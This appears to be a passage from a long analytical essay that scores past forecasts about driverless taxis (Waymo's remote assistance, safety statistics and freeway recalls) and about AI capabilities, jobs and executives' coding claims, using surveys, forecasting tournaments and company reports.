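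The critics are right about the 2032 forecast. The industry's dates were too early, as Brooks said, but his own date for this service was probably too late. In 2018 he described the service as "driverless", compared it to Uber's and did not mention remote advice. An ordinary reader would have said by 2025 that San Francisco had such a service, and Brooks himself wrote that Waymo's looked and felt like one, "8 years earlier than I predicted". In July 2026 he allowed remote help under the 50-city forecast, where it made no difference to his score. If he allowed it under the 2032 forecast too, his only remaining defence would be that Waymo often picks the stopping place itself and rarely drops him at his door. That argument is at least based on his original wording, but it is weak.

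### The people behind the empty seat

A Waymo car steers, brakes and avoids collisions by itself. When its software can't resolve a situation, it contacts a remote agent, who looks at its camera images and gives it an instruction, such as to ignore a dark traffic light or to turn left instead of right. The car then carries out the instruction itself. In November 2025, Brooks stood in the way of a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck outside his house that had a nine-foot load sticking out. The car eventually turned partway, paused for a few seconds and drove off uphill. He inferred that a person had chosen the new position for it.

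For a long time, people could only guess how much the cars depended on such help. Cruise confirmed in 2023 that its cars needed assistance about every five miles, and Brooks wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis were believed to need it "every few miles". *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports better figures for Waymo, taken from official California data. Remote staff helped its cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, which is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and about four per hundred rides. The count may miss brief exchanges while a car keeps moving, but "every few miles" still looks far too frequent for Waymo.

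If each stop takes two minutes of someone's time, about 1,760 stops a day would keep between two and three people busy around the clock, for a service that gave some 51,000 rides a day in September. The real staff must be larger, because requests bunch together and need quick answers, but the cars have plainly eliminated most of the driver's labour.

The software does the driving, but people still handle many of the exceptions, so whether this counts as autonomous work depends on which part of the job is meant. No remote agent watches each car or could brake in time to prevent a crash, so the software alone makes the decisions on which lives depend. But without people standing by to step in, cars would sit blocked in the street. Waymo points to an outside audit that judged its arrangements in line with industry practice and called the cars autonomous. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles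 at MIT, told Fortune that "It is not autonomous driving", only highly automated driving with many people behind the scenes (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### How many miles it would take

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their formula is the exact version of the rule of three, with miles as the trials. If R is the chance that a human driver covers a mile without a death, and C is the confidence required, the number of miles that a fleet must cover without a death is

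n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With C at 95%, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −0.0000000109, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in about its first six years.

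That total assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. A fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. A fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone. Researchers therefore now know a good deal about how often driverless cars injure people, but still can't say how often they kill them.

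By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum, but this doesn't settle how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. People have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatalities separately. The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes deaths on freeways, on country roads and on motorcycles.

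Software updates weaken the evidence further. The formula assumes that the same driver drove every mile, but Waymo keeps updating its software, and its published results pool the miles of all versions. A new version might handle cyclists better but roadworks worse. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every three months. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If nobody had died, those miles would show only that the version's death rate was below 9 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human average. The problem is much smaller for injuries. At their usual rate, Waymo's cars would have about 22 injury crashes over that distance, so a version that was twice as dangerous would probably stand out within a quarter.

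Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they released the cars, and recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* later argued for early release, partly because cars in wide use would cover more miles and improve faster. The argument is sound if the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers at release. Test driving can't establish in advance that they would cause fewer deaths, so regulators have to judge from injuries, near misses and simulations.

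### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent.

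These figures come from Waymo itself, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The most questionable step is raising the human injury rate on the assumption that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The data also include little driving in snow, because the cities get almost none.

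An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, found a similar pattern. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kind that people normally report to the police. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to Smart Cities Dive. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than people only in Austin. Its service there was just starting up in those years, and Waymo has since reported 84% fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers.

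On the streets where it operates, Waymo is very probably much better than the average driver at avoiding injuries. It gives more than half a million rides a week, and passengers no longer have to join a trial or sit beside an employee. Google first sent a passenger out alone on a public road in 2015, when a blind man named Steve Mahan rode through Austin. If that ride counts as the demonstration, routine use took five years to reach the suburbs of Phoenix and nearly nine to reach San Francisco, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in June 2024.

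### Cruise, Tesla and Zoox

For a while GM's company Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. GM halted the service and ended it permanently in December 2024.

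Sceptics read too much into Cruise's failure, which showed that one company was not ready and that hiding a problem from a regulator can end a business faster than the problem would. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be just around the corner. Five months later Waymo opened to the whole of San Francisco.

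Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In October Musk said the fleet there would grow to 500 by the end of the year. In November he spoke of doubling it, which would have made about 60. He had also said Tesla would open in six other cities in 2025, but according to Brooks it opened in none of them that year. Brooks doubts that the company will ever run a real service, and he wrote in July 2026 that its taxis still had people in them or in a car following behind.

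Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses vehicles with no steering wheel. It operates in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and in mid-2026 it was still not fully open to the public. Brooks considers it the only serious rival to Waymo in the United States.

### A blackout and a closed lane

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers must by law treat a dark junction as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Waymo's software could do this, but it sometimes sent a request to a remote agent for confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company suspended its service.

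A remote staff that can easily handle 1,760 requests spread over a day may fail when hundreds arrive within minutes. Human drivers don't have this problem, because each one decides independently what to do at a junction. Waymo responded with an update that tells cars about an outage so that they can proceed more decisively and ask people for help less often. This should prevent the same jam, but it also removes a check that the company had added out of caution, and a large earthquake could overload the remote staff in some other way.

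Freeway driving caused more lasting problems. Waymo began offering freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, which Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) called a milestone. In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide after its cars entered construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo made corrections and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

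*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars again had incidents with closed lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another drove onto the shoulder to try to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. There were no collisions or injuries.

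On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It later recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over a fault involving closed freeway lanes. Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect and does not require the cars to go back to a workshop. Waymo had no final fix by the end of November, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also covers a second recall, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault with new software.

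### Why the record and the ban can both be justified

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes comes from city streets, which partly explains why a regulator would ban its cars despite that record. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so its safety there is unproven. Driving well at 30 miles an hour among parked cars is weak evidence that it can handle closed lanes at 65.

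Even a record that included freeways could hide the problem, because a car may meet a closed lane only once in thousands of miles. If it handles everything else very well but drives into one closure in twenty, its average will hardly change, even though the danger to people working there is considerable. Eleven incidents without an injury add nothing to the injury statistics, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, they are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident.

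Waymos running the same software are also liable to make the same mistakes. When a person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually gets it right, but three Waymos made the same error near Burlingame. A state can take away one bad driver's licence, but the nearest equivalent for a software fault is to restrict the whole fleet.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, said in July that regulators should judge Waymo's cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. Human drivers enter roadworks too, and kill people there. Passengers who switch from a Waymo to an ordinary taxi on the freeway may face more risk. The ban could cause net harm if Waymo's cars enter closed lanes less often than human drivers do, but nobody has published figures that would show whether this is the case.

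But the eleven incidents in six weeks formed a pattern, and they came after a recall and a correction that were supposed to prevent them. By November the DMV had reason to doubt Waymo's ability to fix this fault, whatever its average safety record. The restriction was also a small burden compared with the possible harm, since the cars could still take passengers by other streets. The DMV had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023, but in 2026 it barred Waymo from only one kind of road and left the rest of its service running. The restriction came seven months after an update to the DMV's rules that, according to the California State Assembly (2026), gave it new enforcement tools.

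To resume freeway service, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Sataua reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

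## How forecasts of AI have scored since researchers began counting, 2012 to 2026

People remember Simon's and Hinton's forecasts because they were bold, so they are a poor guide to how forecasters do in general. A fairer test scores a large collection of forecasts, including the dull ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was an early attempt, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

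### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Experts had made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs had made the other 33. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the others (39%). A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but the predicted date fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of 55 cases.

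They found no sign that experts were better than other people at dating human-level AI. But they could not measure accuracy directly, because only 15 of the 95 dates had passed by 2012. Someone who predicted in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 belongs to the suspicious cluster and may still be right. Two groups can also choose similar dates for different reasons, and one group's reasons can be better. The stronger finding is that the experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them will have been wrong by decades whenever human-level AI arrives.

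Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for this. Experts judge well when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback. It is also much easier to predict how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needed a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They wrote that its age suggested it was probably not about to be solved, but a mathematician working with an AI proved it 14 years later.

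For their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers score the predictions in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Simon had also scored his own 1957 forecasts generously, so it is better for someone other than the forecaster to do the scoring.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

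Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. They asked when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other respondents a similar question about every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the largest round, from October 2023.

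| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The respondents already knew about language models, so a shift of that size suggests that many of their dates came from a general impression of progress, which a striking product can change quickly.

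The 2023 forecasts were 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, and the one about occupations told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, so the 69-year gap is not an estimate of the deployment lag. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The definitions therefore imply nearly the same date, although *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap to a difference between them. The wording is a more likely cause, because "every occupation" may bring surgeons and schoolteachers to mind in a way that "every task" does not. Any report that quotes the 2047 date should therefore also quote 2116.

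The surveys also included narrower milestones, and enough time has passed to score some of those from 2016.

| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | about 2024 | Early, by 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 | Early, by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | about 2050 | Early, in 2025 |
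| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Open. The company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 |

The Putnam forecast missed by about 25 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The early milestones all involve text, code or mathematics, while the late one requires physical manipulation.

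The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and train it further without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

In the best-known forecast about AI and jobs, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using official data on how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skills. The model calculated each of the 702 occupations' probability of being automatable, and those above 70% counted as high risk.

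In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid Frey and Osborne's estimate using survey data on the tasks individual workers did. They found that 9% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. Their figure was lower mostly because work varies within an occupation. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk, for example, but only about a quarter of those clerks did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

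Frey and Osborne described the 47% of jobs only as "potentially automatable" over "perhaps a decade or two", and they expressly did not estimate how many of them employers would automate. Their forecast is almost impossible to score, because it has no test for whether a job is potentially automatable and its deadline could be as late as 2033. Newspapers often reported the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and read that way it has done badly so far. The number of Americans on payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025. Accountants and auditors, at 94% risk, became more numerous. Telemarketers, at 99%, lost more than half their jobs, though cheaper labour abroad and people's reluctance to answer calls from strangers probably contributed.

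Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and much of it now looks reversed. Their model gave mathematicians a 4.7% risk of automation, developers of software applications 4.2% and writers 3.8%, while restaurant cooks got 96% and roofers 90%. They assumed that creative work would be automated last, and they expected too much of robots and too little of software that writes.

### A tournament in 2022

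In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known first. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

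| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have given every one too low a probability. It is therefore fairer to count the low forecasts as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

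The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal score in July 2025 by working on the problems for hours without outside tools. Even people who expected rapid progress had thought this unlikely. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a bet from early 2022 between two researchers who worry about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps in ability, put the chance of gold by 2025 at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano put it at 8% or less. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem by then at 4%. That forecast did better, because the 2025 gold-level systems solved five of the six problems but failed the hardest.

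The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their pooled forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the rule. Meehl's clinicians had likewise done no better than much simpler formulas. The trend rule had an advantage here, though, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

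### Forecasts that expired within weeks

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions several hundred experts and about 60 superforecasters. The rounds are frequent, so errors in their forecasts show up quickly.

In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved in 25 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Those figures would put even odds at around 2037. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had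 found with the company's model Claude. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accepted it.

An event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so this alone doesn't show that the panel forecast badly. Some members also gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought ruled out the early dates regardless of AI's ability.

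AI matched experts' 2030 forecast for a programming test within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. That is weak evidence of its true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best result, so a lucky run can settle it.

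The panel's forecast of time horizons became outdated almost as quickly. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026 the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

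The same experts remained cautious about the long run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If so, their median year was 2050. The definition required the AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful desk work in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel raised its estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 only slightly. A later round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers benefits such as longer lives, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts for years.

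Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has followed AI progress more closely than most panel members, but she made a similar mistake. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest software time horizon, at 50% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

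In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned her forecast of 24 hours and guessed more than 100. The estimate was still below her forecast, but ten months remained, and even at the old pace the horizon would pass 30 hours by December. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on a simpler count. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person over eight hours. Her new forecast may be hard to score, because she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure such a horizon.

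### Slow on ability, fast on use?

These errors suggest that recent forecasts of what AI can do have underestimated its progress, while forecasts of its unsupervised use, such as those about robotaxis and radiologists, were too early. This difference might only reflect who was forecasting. Academics and hobbyists with little at stake made most of the forecasts of test scores, and executives with something to sell made many of the forecasts about use.

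A better test has the same people forecast both. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Most had a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
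|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

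They were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst error, which went against the pattern, was to expect only about half the revenue that customers' use of AI produced. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which is still far too low. Cotra, who came third in this contest, was somewhat high on the tests and also much too low on revenue.

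So there is no general rule that AI spreads more slowly than forecasters expect. The forecasts that proved too early mostly depended on people letting AI work unsupervised. Test results and revenue are poor measures of that, since revenue also comes from supervised use.

Forecasters have also sometimes expected abilities too early, as with the laundry robot. Daniel Kokotajlo did so in a year-by-year account of the future up to 2026, which he wrote in 2021 and many readers later found impressive. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that his entry for 2022 introduced "bureaucracies", his word for the software that lets language models work as agents. Such software became popular in 2023 and seldom finished substantial jobs before 2025. Company leaders have also promised abilities that arrived late or not at all.

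Where forecasts have been too late for test scores and too early for unsupervised use, simple arithmetic may explain part of the error. A question about a test usually depends on the best score by any system. If five laboratories each have a 20% chance of reaching some score by a given date, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Unsupervised use needs several conditions to hold together, such as accurate software, a regulator's permission, insurance, willing customers and a way to deal with exceptions. If each of these five has an 80% chance of being in place by the date, the chance that all of them are is 0.8^5, or 33%. A forecaster who considers only a typical laboratory and a typical obstacle will therefore predict the test score too late and unsupervised use too early. Laboratories copy each other and obstacles are connected, so both effects are smaller than in these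 examples, but they are in the same direction.

The panel's forecast for driverless taxis will help show whether people without a product to sell also expect unsupervised use too soon. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Since late 2024 Waymo has grown from roughly 150,000 rides a week to more than 500,000, so the share is now about 0.9% if the total number of trips has stayed level. Four more years at that growth rate, about 80% a year, would bring the share to around 10%.

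## Dated promises about AI programmers and researchers, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can score the panel's taxi forecast until the end of 2030. Technology company leaders have made much shorter-term forecasts about programmers and AI researchers, and the deadlines for the best-known ones have passed. These forecasts are about the industry's own work, which its leaders ought to understand better than radiology or driving.

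| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | An AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 ("probably") | Missed, arguably true in 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | True of programming, but the wording made it hard to fail |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed. Close to true of Anthropic by May 2026, still false of the industry |
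| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2025 | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers | One year | Missed |
| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | A billion agents on the company's platform | End of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |

The entries for Schmidt and Benioff come from Keenable's timeline *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which notes that Benioff's figure of one billion was a company goal.

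### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, so he was forecasting supervised use. His forecast was more specific than most executives' because it included a number and a date. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" in its article, but a photo caption omitted it and reported that he had announced AI would write all code within a year.

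The best evidence from around the deadline is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research seven months after the forecast. It estimates that AI wrote about half the lines added to Anthropic's shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate was an informed guess based on public remarks and conversations with employees. In an interview at the time, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. Asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

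The percentage depends heavily on what counts as code. Programmers also write scripts that they run once and throw away, and AI wrote most of those earlier than it wrote finished software. If a company has four lines of script for every line of merged code, and AI writes all of the scripts and half of the merged code, the company can honestly report 50% counting only merged code or 90% counting both. Redwood Research thought that a count including every useful script would have put Anthropic closer to 90%, but that most listeners would have understood Amodei to mean merged code.

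By that stricter measure, Anthropic nearly reached the forecast level in 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software rather than people. If the forecast was only about Anthropic, it was about eight months late, or somewhat more.

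But Amodei had said "the code", without mentioning Anthropic, and the forecast has still not come true for the industry fifteen months after its deadline. Cross (2026), *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, takes the 47% from a survey of developers by the software company JetBrains. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports Google's figure of 75% for April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. It also cites a survey by the company Sonar, whose respondents attributed 42% of their 2025 code to AI, including code that AI had only helped with, and expected 65% in 2027. These figures describe different people and use different definitions, so averaging them would be meaningless, but only Google's is anywhere near 90%.

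### Engineers, agents and an intern

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts AI Might Replace Mid-Level Engineers In 2025*). A year later, Meta's finance chief reported that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents (Calf Kicker's *Meta’s Zuckerberg*). That is a substantial gain, but it should have been much larger if Meta could make unlimited copies of a mid-level engineer. Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, reported that Zuckerberg now expected a "major AI acceleration" in 2026, with Meta trying to catch up with its rivals.

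The forecast looks more accurate with a deadline one year later. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended programming sessions without needing correction, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the figure is uncertain. Anthropic also says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, which is part of a mid-level engineer's job.

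Altman's forecast is harder to score. He wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Coding agents did both at Meta, if the company's figures are right, but agents were still rare in most other occupations at the end of the year. One example is enough to make the forecast true, and it would not have been false without one, because Altman wrote only that this might happen.

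OpenAI's research intern is the only target on the list that its owner reported meeting on time. In October 2025, Altman said the company was on course for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

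Much of OpenAI's evidence is about use. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day worked by a person in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have raised the number anyway. The most informative figure is that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

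Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises OpenAI for judging itself by its own definition and measurements. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the definition is reasonable, since human interns also work under direction and nobody expects them to choose the research programme. OpenAI probably did meet its goal as a claim about capability, because an agent that sometimes completes a task of a few days satisfies it. The goal did not require the agent to work reliably or autonomously.

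### How sixteen programmers misjudged their own speed

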